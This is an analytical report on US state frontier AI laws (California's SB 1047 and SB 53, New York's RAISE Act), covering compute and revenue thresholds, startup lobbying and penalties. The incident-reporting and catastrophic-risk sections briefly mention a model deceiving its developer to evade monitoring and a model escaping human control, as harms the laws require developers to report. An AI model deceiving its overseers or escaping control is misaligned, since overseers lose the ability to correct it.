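Many startups save a lot of money by adapting open models, whose weights anyone can download, instead of training their own. The bill mattered to those startups even if it never applied to them, because it could affect which models larger companies were willing to release.

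Midha objected that the bill held developers responsible for misuse by people who had modified their models. He compared this to making a car manufacturer liable for accidents in cars that drivers had altered, and called for "zero liability at the model layer". The startup incubator Y Combinator made a similar argument in an open letter. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes the letter's warning that developers often can't predict all the ways people will use their models. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed the letter, including some in healthcare and finance.

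Y Combinator also claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, because they had to certify facts to the state under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that a wrong prediction made in good faith isn't one. Andreessen Horowitz answered that officers would still have to swear to vague judgments about risk, and that startups would hire lawyers to list every conceivable danger. The final bill required a signed statement of compliance but dropped the perjury clause.

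Wiener pointed out that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whatever the model cost. Under his bill, only the Attorney General could sue and, according to Wiener, only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But the final text also allowed the Attorney General to seek penalties when a violation created an imminent threat to public safety, and to ask a court for an injunction.

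The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the cheapest model the bill could cover, that meant about $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages. Such sums might not stop a large company from training a model, but they could affect whether it releases the weights, since it can't recall them.

Wiener had meanwhile narrowed the rules for open models. Critics objected to the shutdown requirement because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so he amended it to cover only models that the developer still controlled. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model past a separate threshold would become its developer and take on the duties. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over unmodified copies and some modified ones, and could not release a model that posed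 an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Part of the small firms' argument still held. Engine argued that the bill would discourage companies from developing and sharing models, and that startups benefit when those companies compete on price and quality. Andreessen Horowitz added that startups could lose a model they depended on if the Attorney General won an order to shut it down. Neither letter included an estimate of how many models developers would withhold or how much startups would pay for replacements. The bill would not have affected the open models then in use, since none had reached 10^26 operations, so the risk concerned later, larger models.

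### Who was on each side

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta and Google opposed SB 1047 alongside Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would deter innovation, and Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

Midha had called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large firms would use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape the rules against smaller rivals. Large technology companies' opposition to the bill weakens that charge but doesn't disprove it, since a company can dislike a rule and still gain from it if the rule hurts its competitors more. But this bill exempted the smaller competitors, at least from the direct costs. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* offered the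 simpler explanation that large technology companies opposed the bill because it was aimed at them.

The *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) from NVCA, the national trade association for venture capital investors, counts more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised money since 2020. The bill could have directly reached only a small share of them. Even forty startups, a number nobody predicted for its first years, would have been less than 1 percent.

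The bill's supporters also claimed to speak for small companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The last of these belongs to a national network that campaigns against monopoly power, so its support is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill protected incumbents. The committee also recorded support from technology companies and labour organisations.

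Besides the exemption, the sponsors' case to startups included CalCompute, a public computing service meant to give them and academic researchers access to chips. The bill would have begun planning the service. Engine liked this part because computing was one of the main barriers to developing AI, but wanted the state to pursue it in a different bill. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, listed protecting startups and open-source developers among the bill's goals.

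### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. For example, a model designed to work with biological data could be cheap to train and still help someone make a weapon.

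The startups had mostly complained that the bill would cover too many developers, but Newsom's objection implied that it covered too few. Moving the cost floor to address one objection would have made the other problem worse.

The June amendment had widened the gap. Before it, a clause could have extended the bill to a cheaper model that matched the general capabilities of a 10^26 model from 2024. The clause might still have missed a narrow biological model with weak general abilities, but it would have covered developers who reached the frontier more efficiently. Wiener dropped it while trying to protect startups and clarify which models the bill covered.

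Newsom's second objection was closer to the startups' position. The bill's strict standards didn't depend on whether people used a model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so they could apply to a large model performing basic tasks. Engine and Midha also wanted the law to focus on dangerous uses. But regulating uses would do little to prevent someone from stealing a model's weights before release, a risk the bill addressed. Newsom accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols.

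### The Little Tech campaign after the veto

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Little Tech Agenda* in July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. They used "Little Tech" to mean startups as a political interest distinct from large technology companies, and promised to support or oppose politicians based on their positions on startups. The firm has since pushed for national AI rules that would replace many state laws and focus on harmful uses of AI.

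In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill, and lawmakers again adjusted its coverage with smaller developers in mind. That July the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a new $100 million revenue threshold, added "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". In a later analysis, the committee reported that the bill's sponsors had raised the threshold to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits and struck the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition, all to address opponents' concerns.

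Those changes responded to complaints about SB 1047, including the fear that officials would later move the threshold. But a higher threshold could never fully satisfy the Little Tech campaign. Midha had already rejected the $100 million floor because the bill still regulated "the model layer itself", an objection that applies to duties on developers even when every startup is exempt.

The campaign moved into elections in August 2025, when a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with commitments of more than $100 million. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group's early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman is among its main donors, so it is hard to describe the group as representing only small companies. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a congressional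 candidate who had sponsored a frontier safety bill in the New York legislature.

### Which companies count as startups

Andreessen Horowitz disclosed to Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, including several that had raised well over $100 million for training. The companies' own funding announcements name the firm as an investor in some of the best-funded new laboratories:

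- xAI, which raised $6 billion in May 2024;
- Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in September 2024;
- Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025.

Andreessen Horowitz also led a large funding round for Mistral, the French developer of open models, in December 2023. Transformer reports that both Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI. These holdings gave the investors a financial interest in how the bill treated frontier developers, as well as in how it treated the many small companies they fund. This is a reason to ask which of their companies each argument describes, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

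Andreessen Horowitz's letter uses "startup" for two very different kinds of company. It can only mean well-funded laboratories when it claims that startups' training costs exceed $100 million. Its warning that startups lack the "armies of lawyers" that large software companies employ suggests a small firm that has to pay expensive outside counsel. Andreessen Horowitz tries to connect the two by saying that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on compute and have little left for lawyers. But a company that can spend $100 million on compute for one model could plan for a compliance bill of $2 million, which would add 2 percent to that cost.

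SB 1047 would have placed no developer duties on a two-person company that builds a medical assistant on an open model, so the $100 million floor did not directly affect it. But its founders would have had reason to worry if Meta or Mistral decided not to release the next model. Raising the floor would have helped them only if it exempted the company training that model, which would have meant exempting a developer with enough money to compete at the frontier.

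## California's SB 53 and the $500 million revenue test

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law mostly requires developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. It applies only to developers that train models above a compute threshold, and its main duties apply only to those whose annual revenue also exceeds a threshold. A startup below the revenue threshold that trains a large enough model is therefore exempt from the main duties but must still meet the others.

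### The three definitions

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general-purpose output and be adaptable to many different tasks. A model designed only for biological data would probably not qualify, however much compute its developer used. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it could miss small, specialised models, but SB 53, which he signed, also leaves them out.

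The 10^26 total includes fine-tuning and other later training by the developer, a rule that matters most to companies building on existing models.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to train one. A company becomes one when it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so the law's employee protections apply before the model is finished. The status has no end date, so a company that trained one such model in 2026 and then fell far behind would still be a frontier developer in 2030 unless legislators changed the definition.

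SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The Act doesn't limit those revenues to ones from AI or from California. A company counts as an affiliate even if control runs through intermediaries.

A laboratory that trained a model with 2×10^26 operations and had revenue of $40 million last year is, on its own, a frontier developer but not a large one. If a manufacturing group with $2 billion in sales controls the laboratory, the group's revenue counts and the laboratory is a large frontier developer. A software company with $2 billion in sales whose biggest model took 5×10^25 operations has no duties under the Act.

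### What each tier owes

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Transparency report when releasing a frontier model | Basic facts about the model and its intended uses | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
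| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | The same, plus no such claims about following its framework |
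| Employees who raise the alarm | No retaliation and no contracts that silence them; notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) told clients in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that SB 53 mainly imposes duties on large frontier developers. Their most demanding duty is the safety framework, which must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack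 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for breaking the commitments it has published. A cautious company that commits to more therefore risks more penalties than a careless one. Exempting a startup from the framework also spares it both the paperwork and the duty to adopt any policy on catastrophic risk.

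Smaller developers have to disclose much less in their transparency reports. They must give their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page, and a developer can include it in the technical summary it publishes with the model. None of it concerns dangerous abilities, so a startup could release a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons and still publish a complete report. The startup would break the law only if it falsely claimed to have done that testing.

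Incident reports give the state more information about safety, but usually after someone has been hurt. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody has been harmed, as long as the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

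### Penalties that reach only large developers

The Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. They cover missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the same reporting rule as a large one, but the Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty from it under the Act.

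Smaller developers face some enforcement. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation. A court can order the company to stop and award the employee legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The Act also leaves duties under other laws in place, and one of those duties might apply to a startup that concealed an incident.

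Still, the exemption is wider than the list of duties suggests, because California requires small frontier developers to report incidents but does not fine them if they fail to. The European Union, by contrast, can fine a small provider of a general-purpose model the same €15 million as a large one. California could have extended the penalty for unreported incidents to every frontier developer at no cost to law-abiding startups.

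Even for large developers, the maximum penalty of $1 million is modest, at no more than 0.2 percent of revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed about $10 million for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered.

### Models below the compute threshold

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish the framework and transparency reports only for its frontier models. A model that stays below 10^26 operations needs no transparency report, even if it outperforms many larger models, as OpenAI's small o1-mini did. The Act encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

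The July 2025 version of SB 53 applied to all of a covered company's foundation models, and the company had to explain which ones it left out of its safety protocol and why. The September amendments limited these duties to models above the compute threshold. This removed one of the main advantages of regulating companies rather than individual models, which is that the law can also cover a capable developer's smaller models.

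The protections for employees remain broader. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener told the committee that they also apply to smaller models. But they bind only frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. An employee at a company whose largest training run took 9×10^25 operations would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

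### How the revenue threshold rose from nothing to $500 million

In April 2025, SB 53 was still a bill to plan a public computing service and protect whistleblowers at AI companies (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), and the Assembly then added the frontier safety duties.

| Version in 2025 | Who owed the main duties | What other frontier developers owed | Who could change the definition |
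|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | No separate tier | The Attorney General, by regulation, from 2027 |
| Committee amendments, July 16 | The same developers, if they had revenue above $100 million | Nothing | The Attorney General, by regulation, from 2027 |
| September 5 and final law | The same developers, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million | Basic reports, incident reports and employee protections | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

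The July 8 version of SB 53 had no revenue or spending threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasted it with New York's bill, which also had a $100 million training-cost test. SB 53 contained a finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations captured only well-resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. On that view, a second test was unnecessary because small companies could not afford that much compute.

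The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) deleted that finding when it added the $100 million revenue threshold. It relied on the California Report's view that compute is an imperfect measure and works best as a first screen. But in the same report, Bommasani and colleagues also advised against generic measures of company size, which include revenue. For the $100 million figure, the committee cited a transparency proposal published nine days before the hearing by Anthropic, one of the developers the bill was meant to cover.

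The next increase, to $500 million, is harder to date, but it probably came shortly before the September 5 amendments, which created the two tiers and replaced the terms "large developer" and "safety and security protocol". The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) considered the July 17 text on August 20, when the bill still had auditing requirements. A later floor analysis from the California Legislature gave the figure as $500 million but still used the older terms.

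Raising the threshold reduced the duties of some companies, but the two tiers added duties for others. Under the July committee version, a frontier developer with revenue of $300 million would have had to publish a safety protocol and, from 2030, undergo yearly independent audits. Under the final law, it has only the lower-tier duties. A frontier developer with revenue of $90 million would have had no duties under the July version and now has the lower-tier ones.

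In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed who the bill should cover but did not estimate what compliance would cost a company with revenue of $100 million or $500 million. Wiener told the committee that he had negotiated the amendments with interested groups and the governor's administration. The administration's involvement mattered because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill. The Assembly passed SB 53 45 to 7 on September 12.

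### What the Attorney General could have changed

The July version of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine "large developer," but the definition had to stay limited to well-resourced developers at the frontier. Critics of SB 1047 had feared that officials would use such a power to bring in smaller companies. Under SB 53, if the Attorney General found that poorer companies, or companies far behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to promptly report this to the Legislature with a proposal for dealing with them, and could not add them to the definition without a new law.

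Removing the power therefore gave small companies little extra protection. It mattered more to rich companies, because the Attorney General could have replaced 10^26 with a lower figure or a test of capabilities, and so covered a wealthy developer that trained very efficiently. The final law also dropped the duty to report to the Legislature about dangerous developers outside the definition. It kept the July version's finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed, but it doesn't require any official to determine when that has happened.

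### The case against using revenue

Three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) objected that SB 53 focused on the developer's size instead of the model's risk. They relied on the California Report's warnings that size tests can miss small developers such as DeepSeek and cover large companies from other industries.

The revenue threshold does not cover a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales, though a spending threshold could. DeepSeek is a poor example of this gap. The company became famous for training strong models with relatively little compute, so the 10^26-operation threshold would probably have exempted those models whatever the company's revenue.

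The warning about other industries is also much weaker when the law combines a revenue threshold with a compute threshold. A supermarket chain that builds a chatbot on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer. To become one, it would have to train its own model with more than 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimate would take about $70 million in chips, and a company that spends that much is doing more than experimenting with AI. As computing gets cheaper, more companies outside the technology industry may reach the compute threshold with modest projects. Their revenue would immediately put them in the upper tier, even if their models were years behind the frontier.

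Counting a whole group's revenue makes sense if the aim is to identify who can afford to comply. A small AI unit inside a manufacturer can usually ask its parent for lawyers and engineers, and without the affiliate rule, any large company could avoid the threshold by putting its models in a subsidiary with no sales. But the rule depends on control, and the Act doesn't set a percentage of shares that counts as control. A cloud company with a large minority stake in a laboratory might supply most of the laboratory's money and computing without being an affiliate. An investor that controls both a laboratory and a profitable retailer would push the laboratory into the upper tier, even if the laboratory received none of the retailer's money.

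Gross revenue also doesn't measure how much cash a developer has to spare. SB 53 counts a developer with $600 million in sales and $3 billion in losses as large, but not one with $400 million in sales and a healthy profit. The company losing $3 billion can still afford to comply, because its investors are willing to pay for much more than a safety framework.

The business groups wanted a risk-based framework for all frontier models, which could have given smaller frontier developers more duties than the final law does. They also wanted weaker enforcement, including at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The Little Tech campaign, by contrast, objected to regulating model development even with an exemption for startups.

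### The case for using revenue

Anthropic supported SB 53 and defended the exemption in its letter to the Legislature. It wrote that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first reason is a good defence of the compute threshold but does little to justify the revenue threshold, which affects only companies that have already trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations.

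The argument about burdens is more relevant. A frontier developer with little revenue may have spent most of its money on training and still need to find customers, and the upper tier requires ongoing work from staff who understand both the law and the model. But even at $2 million a year, that work would cost little compared with the roughly $70 million the developer spent on chips.

Anthropic also argued that the law would create a level playing field, because without it laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If that pressure exists, it also affects low-revenue laboratories, which have the most catching up to do. The revenue threshold lets them skip work that their larger rivals must do. Anthropic's argument for the law therefore counts against the exemption it praised, unless smaller laboratories are too far behind to affect how the leaders behave.

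Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and its allies wrote that SB 53 would impose no burden on smaller companies. Under the final text, that is true for companies below the compute threshold, including almost every startup. Low-revenue companies above the threshold have a light burden.

The strongest practical argument for a revenue test is that companies already measure revenue, so a developer doesn't need to hire engineers to find out which tier it is in.

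Outsiders may not be able to check a developer's revenue, because private companies in the United States usually don't publish their accounts and SB 53 doesn't require developers to file their revenue or training compute with the state. They may therefore not know whether a company that published no framework was exempt or in violation. Disputes can also arise near the threshold because the Act doesn't define gross revenues. If a developer sells $600 million of access through a cloud provider that keeps 20 percent, its revenue could be $600 million or $480 million, depending on whether its contracts lead it to record the full price or only its share.

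### How long the tiers lag behind the company

SB 53 bases a developer's tier on its revenue in the preceding calendar year, so the developer knows its tier early in the year, about when its accountants close the books. A company that finishes a training run in March 2027 can use its 2026 revenue to determine what it must publish when it releases the model. Under a test based on current revenue, it might not know until the end of the year.

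The drawback is that fast-growing companies become subject to the duties late. For example, a developer might have revenue of $200 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027, passing $500 million in July. It would remain in the lower tier until January 1, 2028, so for about six months it could release frontier models to a large customer base without publishing a framework or the results of any risk assessment. If it had passed $500 million in February, the delay would have lasted more than ten months.

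A developer that has not yet sold anything can stay below the revenue threshold for much longer. A laboratory may spend two years building a model, release it in January and not enter the upper tier until the following January. By then it will have long since decided how to test the model and protect its weights. A compute threshold can apply from the start of training, but SB 53 uses one only for the lower tier's duties.

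A developer whose revenue falls from $520 million to $480 million leaves the upper tier the next January, even though its released models are just as capable. Its published framework then stops being legally binding under SB 53 while people go on using those models. Keeping companies in the upper tier for several years after they first enter it would prevent this, but it would place some burden on firms in decline.

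### Does $500 million create a cliff?

Any fixed revenue threshold can produce a cliff effect. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with revenue of $501 million has more duties than one with $499 million, and also faces penalties. The law has no transition period for a company that enters the upper tier, so the company must be ready to comply on January 1.

The direct cost of the extra duties gives a developer little reason to stop growing. If they cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue at the $500 million threshold. A company that gave up $50 million in sales to avoid them would almost certainly lose money. Splitting the company wouldn't help unless the new owners were truly independent, because affiliates' revenue is counted together.

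Delaying sales is more tempting. A developer that expects 2026 revenue of $502 million could postpone a few contracts until January and stay in the lower tier throughout 2027. That would cost it little, and it could gain more than $2 million in value if it planned to release a model in 2027 and preferred not to publish its risk assessments. A fast-growing company could do this for only a year or so, because the postponed sales count toward the next year's total.

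Several factors soften the step up in obligations at $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers already have to publish a report, so crossing the threshold adds to an existing duty. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and a developer that already has a framework has less to gain from avoiding the duty to publish one. The $1 million cap on penalties also limits what a developer risks by crossing the threshold. Legislators made the step smaller in September by removing audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, but this also reduced what the law demands of the largest companies.

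A company that already has more than $500 million in revenue goes from having no duties under SB 53 to having all the upper-tier duties once it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It could avoid the law entirely by training several models at 9×10^25 operations each, though it would give up the improvement that more training could bring.

### The Department of Technology's yearly review

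SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the three definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend whether and how the Legislature should update them. The department cannot change them itself, unlike the agency and board in SB 1047 or the European Commission under the AI Act.

The Act gives the department a target for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider:

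- thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- how early a company can tell whether the law will cover it;
- how complicated it is to find out;
- whether someone other than the developer can check.

The last three closely follow the practical tests in the California Report. They favour different measures, because compute gives earlier notice and revenue is easier to determine.

The target for large frontier developers allows the department to recommend measures other than revenue. A laboratory with $2 billion in the bank is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, even if it has never sold anything. The department could suggest adding capital raised or money spent on AI to the test, so that meeting any one condition would place a company in the upper tier. The department must also align with a definition in federal law or regulation to the extent that this fits the Act's purposes,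 so a federal spending threshold could influence California's definition too.

Meeting the statutory targets would mostly mean raising the compute threshold. As ordinary training runs pass 10^26 operations, a fixed threshold would cover many models that are no longer at the frontier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also expected the compute needed for a catastrophically capable model to fall, and wrote that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities. Such criteria could cover a developer that reaches the frontier with less compute. They would fit less well for a company behind the frontier with an old but dangerous kind of model, because the Act directs the department to keep the definitions focused on the frontier.

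The review will need staff who can assess training methods as well as company accounts. A floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) estimated that the review could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, depending on staffing. California laws ordinarily take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so if legislators act on the first report in 2027, the new definitions would normally apply from January 2028. The 10^26 figure, which dates from 2023, would be more than four years old by then.

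## New York and Illinois: from training cost to revenue, and audits for the largest

In 2026 New York and Illinois adopted California's size test, so a frontier developer now owes the main duties in all three states once its annual revenue passes $500 million. New York's legislature had first passed a test based on training costs, which the governor then had rewritten. Comparing the two versions of New York's law shows who gains from a revenue test.

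### The version of June 2025

Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill. The text that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put duties on any "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. As in SB 1047, a new model counted as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Some models distilled from a frontier model also counted.

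The bill priced computing in the same way as SB 1047 but counted only the final training run, not experiments or abandoned runs. The $100 million total mattered only for companies that distilled other developers' models, because a company that trained a frontier model from scratch would have exceeded it with that one model.

The bill that passed imposed no duties on companies that weren't large developers. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate would have required some companies to write a safety protocol before training a model that would make them large developers. It also required a yearly independent audit. Legislators dropped both requirements before the vote. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison, lists the audit as part of the original law, but the text that passed doesn't include it.

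### Why the governor wanted a revenue test

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it the following year. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that she negotiated the switch to a $500 million revenue test to match California. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a copy of her announcement, quotes her as wanting "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

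Her stated reason was uniformity, which does help developers because they can use the same accounts and compute estimate to determine their status in both states. But uniformity would be a reason to copy any test California had chosen, so it doesn't show that revenue is a better measure than training cost. California's legislators had not estimated what compliance would cost a company with revenue near $500 million, and New York adopted the figure without including its own estimate in the bill or the announcement.

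The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, opposed the 2025 version, warning that it would discourage the release of open models and so hurt the startups and researchers who build on them. The revenue test helps those startups only if the developer they depend on has low revenue, and a large company such as Meta remains in the upper tier. The amendment probably did more for open models by removing a ban on releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and by cutting the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

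### One developer under both versions

A hypothetical laboratory with no affiliates releases two models in New York. It spent $300 million on their final training runs, $150 million each, and had revenue of $40 million last year. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, each run used about 2.1×10^26 operations.

| | Version passed in June 2025 | Version signed in March 2026 |
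|---|---|---|
| Status | Large developer | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
| Safety policy | Write, apply and publish a protocol; review it every year | None |
| Testing | Keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | None |
| Limits on release | Put safeguards in place; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Report on release | No separate report | Basic facts, such as intended uses and supported languages |
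| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| False statements | None made knowingly in the required documents | No materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk or its management |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | None |

Both versions require laboratories to report incidents, but the second covers much less. Under the 2025 version, a laboratory would have had to report a theft of its model weights that was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The final text from the New York State Senate uses California's definition, under which a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. As in California, the Attorney General can't seek a civil penalty under the Act if a laboratory conceals a reportable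 incident.

The laboratory would have had reason to welcome the change. A $10 million penalty would equal a quarter of its revenue. A safety protocol costing $2 million a year would equal 5 percent of its revenue but less than 1 percent of its training spending.

The amendment also covers some developers that the 2025 version did not. If the laboratory had spent the same $300 million on four models at $75 million each, each would have taken about 1.07×10^26 operations, but none would have cost enough to be a frontier model under the 2025 version, so the laboratory would have had no duties. It would now have the lower-tier duties. A software company with $2 billion in sales and a single model that cost $80 million to train would have gone from no duties to all of them.

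The revenue test not only narrows the main duties but also shifts them from companies that spend heavily on training to companies with high revenue. These are often the same companies, but a laboratory that is still raising money can spend heavily on training while it has little to sell.

Neither version covers startups that only use other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. New York also exempts Empire AI, a public research consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. These exemptions depend on the type of organisation and would apply even to a very large training run.

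### Registration and a share of the regulator's costs

New York imposes several duties on large frontier developers that California does not. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who has owned at least 5 percent of it at any time in the past five years, while a publicly traded company need only list owners of 50 percent or more. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes or the model gets a new owner.

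The state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which should make it somewhat easier than in California for outsiders to tell who is exempt. A company missing from the list may be exempt or in violation, but journalists can check the list against news of funding and sales. The ownership details should also help officials work out whose revenue to count.

A company that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus any assessment it owes. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for any company in the upper tier. The Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for a missing document and up to $3 million for later violations, which is a stronger deterrent. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration portal, which developers including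 OpenAI and Anthropic must use by January 1, 2027.

The size of the assessment is still unclear. The Act requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering it, but doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million, for computer systems and staff. If the state recovered all of it in equal shares, each company would pay about $1 million if there were ten, or about $2 million if there were five.

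Splitting the fee equally would weigh most heavily on a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue, which would pay as much as one with a hundred times its revenue. Basing shares on revenue would avoid most of this jump in cost at the threshold. A fee also creates a small conflict over where to set the threshold, because each developer the law exempts leaves the others with more to pay.

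### Can New York's new office change the thresholds?

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the law within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the office had made its first full-time appointment. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* identifies the appointee as Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, and says that department staff were already working on the law.

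DIGIT can adopt rules "to implement the provisions" of the Act, but it almost certainly can't change the thresholds, because the legislature wrote 10^26 operations and $500 million into the definitions and gave no official the power to replace them. From January 2028 the office must produce a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law. Unlike California's Department of Technology, it isn't instructed to review the definitions or keep them aimed at the frontier.

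Still, DIGIT could affect which developers meet the thresholds. Like California's law, the Act doesn't define gross revenues or explain when one company controls another, so DIGIT could issue rules on both. It could also specify how developers should estimate compute. For a company with revenue close to $500 million, an accounting rule might matter as much as a change to that figure.

DIGIT may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, and the Act doesn't expressly limit these to large developers. DIGIT could try to require frontier developers below the revenue threshold to disclose, for example, whether they had tested for dangerous abilities. A developer could argue that the legislature deliberately reserved risk assessments for large developers. Even if such a rule survived, the Act has no civil penalty for a smaller developer that ignored it.

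### Illinois and the annual audit

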